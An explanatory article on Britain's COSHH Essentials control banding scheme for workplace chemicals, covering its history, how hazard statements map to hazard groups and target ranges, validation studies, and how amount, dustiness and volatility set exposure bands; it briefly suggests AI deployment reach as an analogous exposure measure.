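# COSHH Essentials: how chemical hazard bands and exposure bands combine, and whether deployment reach could play the exposure part for AI

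## What COSHH Essentials was built to do

COSHH Essentials is a British scheme for deciding how strictly a workplace should control a chemical. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published it in 1999 for small firms that have no specialist and cannot measure what is in their air. The user looks up how harmful the substance is, judges how much of it the task is likely to put into the air, and uses a table to find which of four control approaches applies. These range from good general ventilation to seeking expert advice. The name comes from the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health (COSHH) Regulations, the main British law on such substances at work.

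The general name for this method is control banding, which means choosing a control from a few set levels by sorting hazards and exposures into broad bands instead of measuring them. The original booklet, HSE's *COSHH Essentials* (1999), gives the example of an invented printing firm that buys a pigment as a fine powder in 20 kg kegs and weighs it out into 2 kg bags. The powder's hazard is its capacity to cause harm, which is the same whether the keg is sealed or open. Exposure starts when someone scoops the powder and breathes the dust. An occupational exposure limit is an official figure for how much of a substance workplace air may contain. If the pigment had one, the firm would have to sample the air at the weighing bench to use it. Under control banding, the safety manager instead notes that the supplier's safety data sheet carries the phrase "harmful by inhalation", that the firm handles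 kilograms at a time, and that the dust hangs in the air. For that combination, the table gives "engineering control", which usually means extracting the dust close to its source.

Hazard and exposure bands both matter because HSE expects controls to be proportionate to risk, getting stricter as the possible health effect gets worse and as it becomes more likely.

### A duty that leaned on exposure limits

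The COSHH Regulations of 1988 replaced piecemeal, prescriptive rules with goals, and left employers to work out how to meet them. An employer must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk, prevent exposure where that is reasonably practicable, and otherwise control it adequately. For inhaled substances, the exposure limits defined adequate control.

Most substances had no occupational exposure limit. Russell, Maidment and colleagues (1998), in *An Introduction to a UK Scheme to Help Small Firms*, put the number with limits at around 600, against more than 100,000 in the European inventory of commercial chemicals. That comparison overstates the practical gap, since the limits generally covered the most widely used substances. Topping, in *Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemicals* (2001), counted several thousand chemicals in regular use, which is a fairer basis for comparison,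 but most of those had no limit either.

The authorities also could not set exposure limits quickly. Dimethylaminoethanol, an irritant whose limit Topping uses as an illustration, was a fairly easy case. Rats that breathed it for 90 days showed no clinical signs at 8 parts per million. The expert committee set the limit at 2 parts per million, averaged over eight hours, because nobody had good data on how irritating it was to people or had examined the rats' tissues at the higher concentration. For substances with no identifiable safe level, including carcinogens that damage DNA, Britain used a second, stricter kind of limit, which typically took three to five years from first discussion to coming into force.

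For substances with no exposure limit, the official code of practice recommended that employers set their own in-house standard. Zalk and Nelson (2006), in *History and Evolution of Control Banding*, report the chemical industry's objection that neither industry nor government could follow this advice, because the work was too technical, toxicological data and experts were lacking, and there were too many substances.

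An exposure limit also doesn't specify how to reduce exposure. Russell and colleagues point out that monitoring is not an end in itself. A firm that measures its air and finds too much solvent still has to work out what to install.

### How little small firms used the limits

HSE sponsored a survey to find out how far the limits influenced what firms did. Interviewers spoke to the managers responsible for health and safety at 1,000 firms that used chemicals. At 400 of these firms the work involved at least some exposure, and the other 600 used chemicals daily. Most firms had ten employees or fewer (75% of the first group and 57% of the second).

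Only 16% of the first group and 30% of the daily users mentioned either COSHH or exposure limits when asked what legal requirements applied to a business working with chemicals. About two in three managers claimed to understand the term "occupational exposure limit", but only 12% of the first group and 28% of the daily users mentioned monitoring, the only direct method, when asked how they would check whether a limit was being met. Hardly anyone in the first group knew that there were two kinds of limit with different duties attached. In a smaller set of interviews, 150 trade union representatives showed slightly better knowledge. Firms mostly relied on what their suppliers told them and on common sense.

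Topping, an HSE official, concluded that turning exposure limits from a professional's tool into a legal duty for every chemical user had "not been a success". The figures support that conclusion. He also inferred from them that poor control came from lack of knowledge rather than unwillingness, because most managers reported taking some steps to protect their staff. That inference is less certain, because the survey recorded what managers said about their own firms and collected no data on whether the controls suited the chemicals.

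One possible response was to publish guidance on setting in-house limits. HSE decided against it, reasonably judging that a firm unaware of the official limits was unlikely to set its own and then work out the controls, such as ventilation, needed to meet them. It set four tests for an alternative: the advice had to give practical help to small and medium-sized firms, make the best use of existing hazard information, be easy to understand, and be easy to obtain.

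### What HSE borrowed and what it added

A working party of the Advisory Committee on Toxic Substances (ACTS) designed the scheme. ACTS advised on chemical risks, and its members were employers' nominees, union nominees and independent experts. The working party could draw on the experience of drug companies, which had faced the same problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s when they were making potent new compounds that toxicologists knew little about. The companies sorted compounds into hazard categories and tied each category to a standard of containment, much as microbiology laboratories already did with biosafety levels. One of these schemes, which Naumann and colleagues published in 1996, had five categories and drew on many air measurements.

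Chemical manufacturers were moving the same way. In 1992 Chris Money matched four grades of evidence that a substance causes cancer to four levels of plant control. Zalk and Nelson think this may have been the first published scheme to link toxicology directly to control. By 1997 the Chemical Industries Association was sorting substances by their risk phrases, the coded warnings that suppliers had to put on safety data sheets. Hazard statements have since replaced risk phrases. In the printer example, "harmful by inhalation" (R20) corresponds to "harmful if inhaled" (H332). Money, then at Exxon Chemical, sat on the ACTS working party with members from Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham.

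These forerunners dealt mostly with hazard. In Zalk and Nelson's account, nobody before HSE had built the likelihood of exposure into a control banding model. HSE estimated it from how much of a substance a firm used and how readily that substance became dust or vapour, both of which a small firm could report without instruments. HSE also wrote the scheme for non-experts and included practical advice on the controls. For AI models, deployment reach (the number of people or organisations that can use a model) might stand in for the quantity and dustiness of a powder when estimating exposure.

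The working party chose to lean towards caution. Russell and colleagues argue that a scheme demanding far too much would lose credibility and make employers reluctant to buy costly, inappropriate equipment, while one that generally demanded too little would fail in its purpose of protecting workers.

### From three papers to a website

HSE staff set out the scheme in 1998 in three companion papers in the *Annals of Occupational Hygiene*. Russell and colleagues gave the rationale and the legal background. Brooke explained how the scheme uses risk phrases to sort substances into hazard groups, and compared these groups with existing exposure limits. Maidment covered exposure and the control approaches.

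The scheme came out in May 1999 as a priced loose-leaf pack, HSG193. It held the step-by-step booklet, two leaflets on the law and sixty control guidance sheets, which gave short illustrated instructions for common jobs such as weighing, mixing or emptying a drum. The trade notice *Free Internet tool for control of workplace chemicals* (2002) announced a free online version called "Electronic COSHH Essentials". HSE later reworked the tool to accept the new hazard statements, as Cleaning Matters reported in *New COSHH essentials e-tool launched* (2015). Users spent several minutes answering questions about the task and the chemical, then received the matching guidance sheets.

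The fullest current account of the method is HSE's *COSHH essentials*, a technical guide of January 2017, which reproduces the 1999 table and marks HSG193 as withdrawn. In September 2025 the landing page for HSE's *COSHH Essentials* still described the online tool and linked to it. By June 2026 the text of that page, HSE's *COSHH essentials*, listed guidance sheets by industry and no longer mentioned the tool. That is weak evidence that HSE has formally withdrawn the tool. HSE's *Control approach 2* page still offered the sheets for engineering controls in March 2026. Without the tool, though, a small firm would have to work through the technical guide to choose among the general sheets, and HSE wrote that guide mainly for occupational hygienists.

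### The logic in four steps

HSE describes four steps behind the table. The first sorts substances into five hazard groups, from A (least serious) to E, so that about the same concentration in the air counts as adequate control for every substance in a group. The second combines the amount in use with the dustiness of a solid or the volatility of a liquid to give four exposure predictor bands. In the third, experts estimate the concentration that would result from applying each control approach to each band. The fourth compares these estimates with the concentrations judged acceptable in the first step and selects a control approach that brings the air within or below them. If ventilation, extraction and enclosure all fall short, the firm needs specialist advice. The working party did the estimating and comparing once, in advance, and put the results in a table, so the printer's safety manager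 never sees a concentration.

### What the scheme leaves out

The table works for solids and liquids that a firm buys, such as inks, degreasing solvents, varnishes and cleaning products. It does not work for gases, or for liquids above their boiling point. It also excludes lead and asbestos, which have their own regulations. Pesticides and veterinary medicines fell outside the labelling rules that generated the risk phrases, so users had no risk phrases to look up. The table does not cover biological agents either, or fire, explosion and damage to the environment, which the employer has to consider separately.

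Work such as sanding wood or welding creates dust and fume that have no data sheet, and the 1999 booklet generally excluded them. HSE has since published trade-specific sheets that are also called COSHH Essentials, so the name can mislead. HSE's *Frequently asked questions*, updated in August 2025, therefore count wood dust, flour dust and some soldering fumes as covered. The advice for these comes from the trade-specific sheets and does not use the table.

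Hazard group E contains the worst substances, including most chemicals that cause cancer, genetic damage or asthma. The scheme has no ready-made control for them and directs users to specialist advice, whatever the amount.

### Where it stands in law

COSHH Essentials is voluntary. HSE told readers of the booklet that they were free to take other action, but that those who followed it would "normally be doing enough to comply with the law". Russell and colleagues wrote, however, that using the scheme does not in itself amount to the suitable and sufficient assessment that regulation 6 of COSHH requires. The two statements can be reconciled because following the booklet involves more than reading a control approach off its table. Its last step covers the employer's remaining duties, such as checking workers' health, measuring exposure where a failed control could do serious harm, and training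 staff.

HSE still gives essentially the same advice. It describes the scheme's output as generic and tells employers to check that the sheets fully describe their task. Exposure limits also still apply, although HSE expected that firms applying the scheme properly would usually keep exposures below them.

In August 1999, HSE sent inspectors a circular titled HSE's *COSHH essentials*. It instructed them to strongly recommend the pack to small firms that were struggling with COSHH, and allowed them to use it as a benchmark of adequate control. HSE said it was confident that the advice would work in the vast majority of situations, citing peer review by professional bodies and extensive trials with small firms. Those trials tested whether people could use the pack, not whether the air ended up clean enough. Under the circular, inspectors could still take enforcement action if they found inadequate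 control at a firm that had followed the guidance, at a level that took account of the firm's efforts.

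## How hazard statements place a substance in a hazard group

The printing firm's pigment carries one relevant hazard statement (H-statement), H332, "harmful if inhaled", which puts it in hazard group B. HSE has sorted 29 H-statements and three extra European ones into the five hazard groups, so the user only has to look up each statement's group.

Many chemicals carry several hazard statements. The user finds the group for each statement and assigns the substance to the most serious one. If any statement concerns harm through the skin or eyes, the user also assigns the substance to group S, which requires precautions such as gloves in addition to those the other group requires.

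*COSHH Risk Assessment Procedure* (Baker, 2016) gives an example from the Daresbury site of a British research council, where staff cleaned vacuum equipment in a bath of trichloroethylene. In today's codes, the solvent's warnings are H350 (may cause cancer), H341 (suspected of causing genetic defects), H315 and H319 (skin and eye irritation) and H336 (drowsiness). H350 and H341 belong in group E and the other three in group A, so trichloroethylene goes in group E. The skin irritation also puts it in group S. Multiple statements from one group don't add up to a higher group, so a substance with only three group A statements stays in group A.

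The table below gives representative hazard statements for each group and the group's target range, which is the band of airborne concentration that HSE treats as adequate control. Concentrations are averages over an eight-hour day, in milligrams per cubic metre for dust and parts per million (ppm) for vapour.

| Hazard group | Dust (mg/m³) | Vapour (ppm) | Representative H-statements |
|---|---|---|---|
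| A | 1 to 10 | 50 to 500 | H315 skin irritation; H319 serious eye irritation; H336 drowsiness or dizziness |
| B | 0.1 to 1 | 5 to 50 | H302 harmful if swallowed; H332 harmful if inhaled; H371 may damage organs |
| C | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 5 | H331 toxic if inhaled; H314 severe burns; H317 allergic skin reaction; H335 respiratory irritation; H373 may damage organs through repeated exposure |
| D | below 0.01 | below 0.5 | H330 fatal if inhaled; H372 organ damage from repeated exposure; H360 possible harm to fertility or an unborn child; H351 suspected carcinogen |
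| E | none | none | H350 may cause cancer; H334 asthma or allergy from breathing it in; H341 suspected genetic damage; H340 may cause genetic defects |

Most hazard statements are grouped by severity. "Harmful", "toxic" and "fatal" if inhaled correspond to groups B, C and D, and the matching statements for swallowing and skin contact follow the same order. Organ damage from repeated exposure is one group higher than organ damage from a single exposure. Skin and eye irritation are in group A, but airway irritation is in group C, which makes sense because the table covers substances people breathe in.

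Group S is less well defined. Russell and colleagues describe it as a sixth band that a substance can belong to in addition to one of the other five. HSE's current guide lists the qualifying effects (irritation, burns or allergy from direct contact, and harm inside the body after absorption through the skin) but not the H-statements. Baker lists the older risk phrases that used to place a substance in group S, but the list includes airway irritation and omits eye irritation, which looks like a slip. Baker advises assuming there is nearly always a skin risk, because most products can irritate or penetrate the skin.

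### Why each range spans a factor of ten

The top of the scale comes from good practice and applies to every substance. HSE holds that, apart from occasional peaks, nobody should work in air containing more than 10 mg/m³ of any dust or 500 ppm of any vapour. Each step from group A to group C lowers the concentration range by a factor of ten.

HSE doesn't explain at length why each target range spans a factor of ten, but two features of the scheme account for it. First, the labels are coarse. *Margins of Safety Provided by COSHH Essentials and the ILO Chemical* (Jones and Nicas, 2006) sets out the toxicity cut-offs behind the old risk phrases. A vapour counted as "harmful" if the concentration that killed half the rats in four hours was between 2 and 20 milligrams per litre. Two vapours with the same phrase could therefore differ tenfold in potency, and a narrower target range would have implied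 precision that the label lacked. Second, HSE assumes that each step up in control, from ventilation to extraction to enclosure, reduces exposure about tenfold. Because the target ranges have the same width, a substance one group more hazardous generally needs control one step stricter.

Group D's range of airborne concentrations has an upper limit but no lower one, because the hazard statements that lead to it set no upper limit on toxicity. A substance that kills at a thousandth of the cut-off for "fatal if inhaled" carries the same statement as one that only just qualifies. A concentration just below 0.01 mg/m³ might be acceptable for the less toxic substance and dangerous for the more toxic one.

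### Group E and the two "suspected" effects

Group E has no target range because HSE cannot confidently identify a concentration that carries no significant risk of genetic damage, cancer arising from that damage, or respiratory sensitisation, in which a person becomes allergic to inhaling a substance. Most poisons cause harm only above some threshold, because the body can cope with smaller doses. But even a very small dose of a substance that damages DNA may carry a small risk. For sensitisers, the dose that starts the allergy is hard to determine, and someone who already has the allergy may react to very little.

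The blank for group E reflects the limits of knowledge. HSE does not claim that only zero exposure is safe, although others have read the blank that way. *Review and Improvement of Chemical Hazard Risk Management of Korean Occupational Safety* describes the group E standard as "0" and replaces it with a tenth of the value for the band below, because a Korean scoring method required a number. The tenth was chosen for convenience and has no toxicological basis. HSE did something similar when it had to choose respirators for group E and gave it the same protection factors as group D.

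H351, "suspected of causing cancer", is in group D, while H341, "suspected of causing genetic defects", is in group E. HSE gives no separate reason for the difference, but one follows from its account of group E. Some substances cause cancer without damaging DNA, for instance by irritating tissue for years, and these may have a safe level. H351 covers suspected carcinogens whether or not they damage DNA. H341 refers to genetic damage itself, for which HSE can't name a safe level even when the evidence is incomplete. A suspected carcinogen that also appears to damage DNA should carry both statements, which puts it in group E because the most serious group applies. HSE puts every substance with H350, "may cause cancer", in group E, however it acts.

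Other schemes group the statements differently. *On the Strength and Validity of Hazard Banding* (Scheffers, Doornaert and colleagues, 2016) compared HSE's grouping with two German public schemes and one that the chemical company Solvay uses internally. Only HSE put H341 and H351 in separate bands. Solvay and one German scheme put both in the second-highest band, and the other German scheme put both in the middle one. The four schemes put H335, respiratory irritation, in three different bands. The paper also applied all four schemes to 229 substances. HSE's grouping put 39% of them in the top two bands, and the German schemes put 24% and 61% there. *A control banding method for chemical risk assessment in occupational settings*, which describes a French scheme, attributes such differences to the lack of any reference method for assigning statements to bands. The French scheme reserves its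 most hazardous band for substances that can kill quickly.

HSE's own list puts EU70, "toxic by eye contact", in group E, which is hard to explain because EU70 has nothing to do with genetic damage, cancer or asthma. Solvay puts it in the middle band.

### Mixtures that the user makes

When a firm buys a mixture, the supplier has already classified it and the user reads the statements as usual. When the firm mixes its own, it has to work out the group from the ingredients. HSE's rules run in order:

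- If any ingredient is in group S, the mixture is in group S.
- If any ingredient is in group E, the mixture is in group E.
- If an ingredient in group D makes up at least 0.05%, the mixture is in group D.
- If an ingredient in group C makes up at least 0.05%, the mixture is in group C.
- If any ingredient carries H334, special rules apply.
- If an ingredient in group B makes up at least 10%, the mixture is in group B.
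- Otherwise the mixture is in group A.

Suppose a firm makes a cleaning fluid from a group A solvent, 12% of a group B solvent and 0.2% of a group C preservative. The group B solvent alone would put the fluid in group B, but the preservative exceeds 0.05%, so the whole fluid goes in group C and takes that group's target range. The fluid's volatility is that of the main solvent.

The user has to continue down the list after reaching group S, because S is added to the letter group, although the first rule read literally ends the search there. Groups C and D share one threshold even though their target ranges differ by a factor of ten, and the threshold for group B is 200 times higher. Group E has no threshold, so a mixture with even a trace of a carcinogen needs specialist advice.

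The special rule for H334, the asthma statement, is the most puzzling. It covers mixtures that contain at least 0.1% but less than 0.5% of an H334 ingredient and whose other ingredients are all from groups A and B. HSE says that classing such a mixture as group C would be over-precautionary, and supplies a separate table of controls that mostly fall between those for groups B and C. But H334 belongs in group E, so the ordinary rules would have put the mixture there, not in group C. The wording would suit H317, allergic skin reaction, which is in group C, and HSE may have carried the rule over from skin sensitisers, though nothing in the guide confirms this.

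Read literally, the rule is also perverse, because it can treat a weaker mixture more strictly than a stronger one. A mixture with 0.3% of an asthma-causing ingredient can qualify for ordinary ventilation when the amount and volatility are low, while one with 0.05% falls outside the special rule, returns to group E and needs specialist advice. HSE probably meant users to disregard H334 below 0.1%, but the guide doesn't say so. A firm mixing anything with an asthma-causing ingredient would do better to ask a specialist than to rely on this rule.

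### From risk phrases to hazard statements

HSE built the hazard groups on risk phrases from an older European labelling system. Britain revoked the last of those labelling rules in June 2015. H-statements come from a United Nations system, the Globally Harmonized System (GHS). For most risk phrases, HSE assigned the equivalent H-statement to the same group. For example, "toxic by inhalation" (R23) and "toxic if inhaled" (H331) are both in group C.

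The wording hardly changed from the risk phrases to GHS, but some of the toxicity cut-offs did. In the comparison by Jones and Nicas, a vapour that killed half the rats at 5 milligrams per litre over four hours moved from "harmful" to "toxic", because GHS raised the range for "toxic" from 0.5–2 to 2–10 milligrams per litre. The substance therefore moves from group B to group C, and its target range falls from 5–50 ppm to 0.5–5 ppm, with no new evidence about its effects on people. The cut-offs for dusts changed much less.

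The switch from risk phrases to H-statements also removed some room for judgement. Baker's list of risk phrases has notes that let an expert with good evidence move a substance down a group, for example from D to C for harm to fertility, but HSE's list of H-statements has no such notes. Local copies of the list can also contain errors. One table in Baker's manual puts H318 (serious eye damage) in group A, while another puts it in group C, as HSE does.

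### How the ranges compare with exposure limits

The working party's ranges are judgements. The usual way to check them is to group substances that have an official exposure limit by their labels and see where the limits fall. If a limit lies below the target range, every concentration in that range would exceed it. The test is lenient because a limit inside the range counts as a match, even though concentrations near the top of the range could be up to ten times the limit.

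Brooke's 1998 comparison covered 111 substances with health-based British limits, and only two had limits below the range. *An Assessment of the Robustness of the COSHH-Essentials (C-E) Target Airborne Concentration* (Vaughan and Rajan-Sithamparanadarajah, 2017) repeated the comparison after the change to H-statements, with 850 substances and limits from nine bodies worldwide. It also used a limited number of derived no-effect levels, which companies calculate when they register a chemical under European law. It concluded that the ranges remained valid.

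Scheffers and colleagues got a less favourable result with 158 gases and vapours and 71 dusts and aerosols, all with well-documented classifications. For dust, the great majority of limits were above the bottom of HSE's range. For vapours, however, 62% of the limits in group A were below the range, as were 25% in group B and 19% in group C. If a group A solvent had a limit of 20 ppm, for example, air at the top of its target range (500 ppm) would contain 25 times the permitted amount.

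The limits within a single group also varied far more than the ranges allow, typically by a factor of 100 for dusts and 1,000 for vapours. HSE's groups explained 25% of the variation in vapour limits, and the other three schemes explained 36% to 41%.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of limits. Scheffers and colleagues left out British limits and others that may take cost or feasibility into account, and used the lowest figure when sources disagreed. About 60% of their limits were companies' derived no-effect levels. This made their benchmark stricter than Brooke's. They also counted gases, which COSHH Essentials excludes. Solvay had an interest in the outcome. It paid for the data processing and employed four of the six authors, and its scheme came first for vapours and joint first for dusts.

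Solvay uses the same vapour ranges as HSE for groups A to C, but its limits fit them better. The two schemes differ in where they place the hazard statements. Solvay puts skin and eye irritation, drowsiness and skin dryness, which are common warnings on solvents, in group B, while HSE puts them in group A. The poor fit in HSE's group A therefore probably has more to do with where HSE put the solvents than with the ranges themselves.

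*Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses and high-throughput screening* tests the H-statements directly, without HSE's groups. The study ranked substances by reference dose, an estimate of how much a person can take in without appreciable harm, and divided them into five equal bands. It compared these bands with the H-statements of 2,719 substances. The most potent fifth included 54% of the substances labelled "fatal if inhaled", 39% of those labelled "toxic if inhaled" and 29% of those labelled "harmful if inhaled". The statements are in the right order but separate substances only loosely. HSE puts that 29% in group B on the "harmful" statement alone, although they are among the most potent substances in the set.

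### Whether agreement with limits shows protection

Jones and Nicas object to using exposure limits as the test. The committees that set limits weigh cost and technical feasibility as well as toxicology, even for some limits they describe as health-based. The paper cites a 1990 analysis by Roach and Rappaport, who found that American limits from 1976 tracked existing workplace exposures more closely than the levels that caused no harm. A scheme that matches such limits may only reproduce what industry already does.

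Jones and Nicas prefer to measure the margin, which is the toxic dose in animals divided by the highest concentration that the target range permits. They take the worst case, pairing the lowest dose that would put a substance in a group with the top of that group's range. For a vapour in group A, the lowest dose is 20 milligrams per litre over four hours, which kills half the rats and is equivalent to 10 milligrams per litre over eight hours. If the vapour has the molecular weight of isopropanol, about 60, the eight-hour concentration is roughly 8.5 times the 500 ppm at the top of the range. With that margin, a worker could stay within the target range and still breathe, all day, more than a tenth of the concentration that kills half the rats.

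Under the risk phrases, the smallest margins that Jones and Nicas found were these:

| Hazard group and effect | Vapour | Dust or mist |
|---|---|---|
| A, death from one exposure | under 10 | 250 |
| B, death from one exposure | under 10 | 500 |
| C, death from one exposure | 5 to 25 | 1,250 |
| C, serious damage over 90 days | under 10, and under 1 for heavier molecules | 190 |

A margin below 1 means that the target range permits more than the lowest dose at which animals could have suffered serious damage. Brooke had already reported in 1998 that this could happen for group C vapours with a molecular weight above 100.

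Vapours do worse than dusts mainly because of the units. The ranges for dust are in milligrams per cubic metre and those for vapour are in parts per million, which allows much higher concentrations by mass. At a molecular weight of 100, the group C ceiling of 5 ppm for vapour is about 20 mg/m³, 200 times the ceiling for dust. The toxicity cut-offs for vapours are at most four times those for dusts, so they offset little of this difference.

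The worst figure is out of date because GHS raised the cut-off for damage from repeated exposure, and HSE's list puts the new statement, H373, in the same group as before. With the cut-offs in Jones and Nicas, the smallest margin for a group C vapour with a molecular weight of 100 rises from about 0.9 to about 7. That is still small compared with the factor of 10,000 by which the US Environmental Protection Agency would divide the lowest harmful dose in a 90-day animal study to protect the public.

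The margin is also a crude measure. The calculation uses only animal data, although regulators can adjust a classification when they have evidence from people. The worst case also won't describe most substances in a group. The American factor of 10,000 protects children and the sick as well as healthy adults, and Jones and Nicas acknowledge that many toxicologists have criticised it. They also note that the scheme's margins were typical of British exposure limits set in the early 1990s. The ranges and the limits came from the same regulatory tradition, which helps explain Brooke's good result.

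HSE wanted the ranges to substitute for exposure limits that didn't exist, so agreement with existing limits is a fair test of them. But agreement doesn't show that air within a range is safe. Scheffers and colleagues compared the ranges with limits chosen to exclude economic considerations, Jones and Nicas compared them with toxic doses, and both found the ranges weaker for vapours than for dust. Scheffers and colleagues used the newer H-statements, so the stricter cut-offs haven't solved the problem.

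Jones and Nicas also criticise HSE for leaving the target ranges out of the booklet, so a firm that could measure its air had nothing to compare the result with. HSE's 2017 guide for specialists includes them.

### What the label leaves out

A hazard group can only reflect what someone has tested and classified. Suppliers classify most substances themselves, and regulators impose a binding classification mainly for the most serious effects, such as cancer and genetic damage. A poorly studied substance may have few hazard statements because nobody has looked for the harm, and so be placed in a low group. In an earlier version of HSE's scheme, group A also included every H-statement not listed in another group. A poorly studied substance can therefore end up in the same group as one shown to be mildly harmful.

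The law also determines which kinds of harm have a hazard statement. In 2023 the European Union added six hazard classes to its labelling law, including one for substances that disrupt human hormones. Great Britain had left the EU by then and did not add them. Northern Ireland still applies EU law, so a supplier may have to warn of hormone disruption on a drum sold in Belfast but not on the same drum sold in Liverpool. Fidra, an environmental charity, told Parliament in March 2026 that British regulators should adopt the new classes. In evidence published alongside Fidra's, the campaign coalition Wildlife and Countryside Link cited a European Commission estimate that the classes could be used to identify 2,320 substances on the market, in 25,520 products.

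The gap for COSHH Essentials is smaller than those figures suggest. Most of the six classes concern persistence in the environment or harm to wildlife, which the scheme doesn't cover. Some hormone disruptors already fall in group D because they carry H360 or H361, the statements for damage to fertility or the unborn child. The remaining gap consists of hormone disruptors that meet the EU's test but have no other serious classification. COSHH Essentials would group these by their milder hazard statements, if they have any.

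By May 2026 Britain had still not decided whether to adopt the new hazard classes. HSE's *Changes to the GB CLP Regulation* (2026) lists that year's amendments to the labelling law, and the new classes are not among them. In its *Survey on GB CLP Regulation*, open until 31 May, HSE asked businesses what adopting them would involve. Even if Britain adopted the classes, HSE would still have to assign each new health statement to a hazard group.

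## How amount, dustiness and volatility set the exposure predictor band

HSE places a task in an exposure predictor band using only the amount of the substance and its dustiness or volatility. The bands run from EP1, where little of the substance is likely to become airborne, to EP4, where a lot is likely to.

Russell and colleagues explain that HSE limited the scheme to these two factors to keep it easy to use. Zalk and Nelson report that Maidment, in *Occupational Hygiene Considerations in the Development of a Structured Approach* (1998), thought more factors would make it too complicated for the manager of a small firm.

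### The amount in use

The user picks one of three amounts.

| Amount | Solid | Liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Small | grams | millilitres |
| Medium | kilograms | litres |
| Large | tonnes | cubic metres |

The amount means what goes into one operation or batch, not what the firm keeps in store or uses in a year. The printing firm, which weighs out its pigment by the kilogram, uses a medium amount. In the other worked example in HSE's 1999 booklet, a lacquer maker adds 50 to 100 litres of an invented liquid called citox to each batch, which is also a medium amount. The booklet gives no figures for the boundaries between small, medium and large, but advises anyone in doubt to choose the larger amount. *Evaluation of the COSHH Essentials Model with a Mixture of Organic Chemicals* (Lee, Slaven and colleagues, 2011) tested the scheme at an American paint plant, counting less than 2.5 litres as small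 and more than 1,000 litres as large.

The amount used is harder to classify when a job repeats, although a German team led by Tischer, whose work Zalk and Nelson review, judged it a straightforward input. Workers at the paint plant used about 7,500 litres of acetone per shift to wash buckets, and Lee and colleagues classed this amount as large. But one worker washed about 15 large buckets in a shift, so if each bucket counts as an operation, the amount is roughly 500 litres, which is medium.

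It is also unclear what amount to enter for a mixture. Jones and Nicas (2006), in *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations*, took the online tool's question to mean the volume of the whole mixture, while Lee and colleagues entered each ingredient separately. The paint batches in Lee's study used about 2,600 litres of solvent per shift, of which 15 litres were toluene. The amount of toluene is medium if entered on its own, but large if the user enters the whole mixture.

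### How dusty a solid is

For solids, the user compares the material with three descriptions in HSE's booklet.

| Dustiness | Form | What the user sees | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | pellets that don't break up | little dust | PVC pellets, waxed flakes, prills (small beads) |
| Medium | crystals or granules | dust that settles quickly and stays on surfaces | soap powder |
| High | fine, light powder | clouds that hang in the air for several minutes | cement, carbon black, chalk dust |

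Safety data sheets may not mention dustiness, so the printer's safety manager relied on experience and a talk with the union safety representative. Anyone in doubt should choose the dustier description. Tischer's team thought the dustiness input needed more work. Jones and Nicas had to rate the dustiness of powders from written accounts of bag-filling in American factories. They rated cement, carbon black and starch high, sugar and fertiliser medium, and petroleum resins low.

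Dustiness depends as much on the material's form as on the substance, so a firm can sometimes lower its exposure band by buying pellets instead of powder. The printing firm can't do this, because only a fine powder disperses properly in ink.

### How volatile a liquid is

Volatility is a liquid's tendency to turn into vapour. HSE judges it from the liquid's boiling point and the temperature at which the firm uses it. At room temperature, volatility is high if the boiling point is up to 50 °C, medium if it is between 50 °C and 150 °C, and low if it is above 150 °C.

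Heating a liquid makes it evaporate faster, so the cut-offs have to rise with the process temperature. HSE's 2017 guide gives these rules, with all temperatures in °C:

- Volatility is high if the boiling point is at most 2 × process temperature + 10.
- Volatility is low if the boiling point is at least 5 × process temperature + 50.
- Volatility is medium if the boiling point lies between the two.

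The lacquer maker uses citox, which boils at 134 °C, in a reactor at 50 °C. At that temperature the cut-offs are 110 °C and 300 °C, so citox has medium volatility. If the firm ran the reactor at 62 °C, the lower cut-off would reach 134 °C and citox would count as highly volatile. Users of the booklet can skip the arithmetic and read the answer off a graph with the same dividing lines.

If the temperature varies during the task, the user takes the highest. This rule is awkward in some cases, such as vapour degreasers, which clean metal parts with hot solvent vapour and so keep the solvent close to boiling. The online tool did not accept temperatures above the boiling point, and Jones and Nicas entered one 5 °C below it. Under HSE's rules, any solvent that close to boiling is highly volatile. But cooling coils in the tank condense most of the vapour, and American regulators treat a very well-run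 degreaser as giving off none.

HSE's advice on mixtures is inconsistent. The 1999 booklet tells users to take the lowest boiling point among the ingredients, while the 2017 guide tells them to use the volatility of the main solvent if the firm makes the mixture itself. For example, a firm might make a cleaner for use at room temperature, mostly from a solvent that boils at 160 °C, with a little acetone, which boils at 56 °C. The cleaner would have medium volatility under the booklet's advice but low volatility under the guide's.

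### The vapour pressure behind the boiling point

The scheme uses boiling point as a proxy for vapour pressure, the pressure a vapour reaches above its liquid when evaporation and condensation balance. HSE classes a vapour pressure below 500 pascals (Pa) as low volatility, 500 to 25,000 Pa as medium and above 25,000 Pa as high. HSE treats a liquid whose vapour pressure reaches one atmosphere (101,325 Pa) at room temperature as a gas, and the scheme doesn't cover it.

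A low-volatility liquid can still produce a high concentration of vapour. Air saturated with a vapour at 500 Pa contains 4,934 parts per million (ppm), almost ten times the 500 ppm that HSE accepts as the ceiling for any vapour. Low-volatility liquids are usually tolerable in an open workplace because they evaporate slowly and fresh air dilutes the vapour.

Safety data sheets often give the vapour pressure at one temperature when the firm works at another. HSE converts between them with this formula:

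ln P = −10.6 × (Tb/T − 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, P is the vapour pressure in atmospheres, Tb is the boiling point and T is the temperature of use, both in kelvin (°C + 273).

The formula combines two older results. The Clausius–Clapeyron equation relates vapour pressure to temperature through the heat needed to evaporate the liquid:

ln P = −(L/R) × (1/T − 1/Tb)

L is the heat needed to evaporate one mole and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. By Trouton's rule, L divided by Tb is about 88 joules per mole per kelvin for many liquids. Dividing 88 by 8.314 gives 10.6, so the boiling point is the only property the user needs to know. At the boiling point T equals Tb, so ln P is 0 and P is one atmosphere, as it should be.

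For citox at 50 °C, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The boiling point is 134 + 273 = 407 K, and the temperature of use is 50 + 273 = 323 K.
2. Tb/T − 1 = 407/323 − 1 = 0.260.
3. ln P = −10.6 × 0.260 = −2.76.
4. P = 0.0635 atmospheres, or about 6,400 Pa.

That is medium volatility, which agrees with the boiling-point rule.

When the data sheet gives a vapour pressure, the user solves the formula for a notional boiling point, then uses that boiling point to calculate the vapour pressure at the new temperature. For example, a liquid with a vapour pressure of 300 Pa at 20 °C has low volatility and a notional boiling point of about 181 °C. At 60 °C, the formula gives a vapour pressure of about 2,200 Pa, which is medium volatility.

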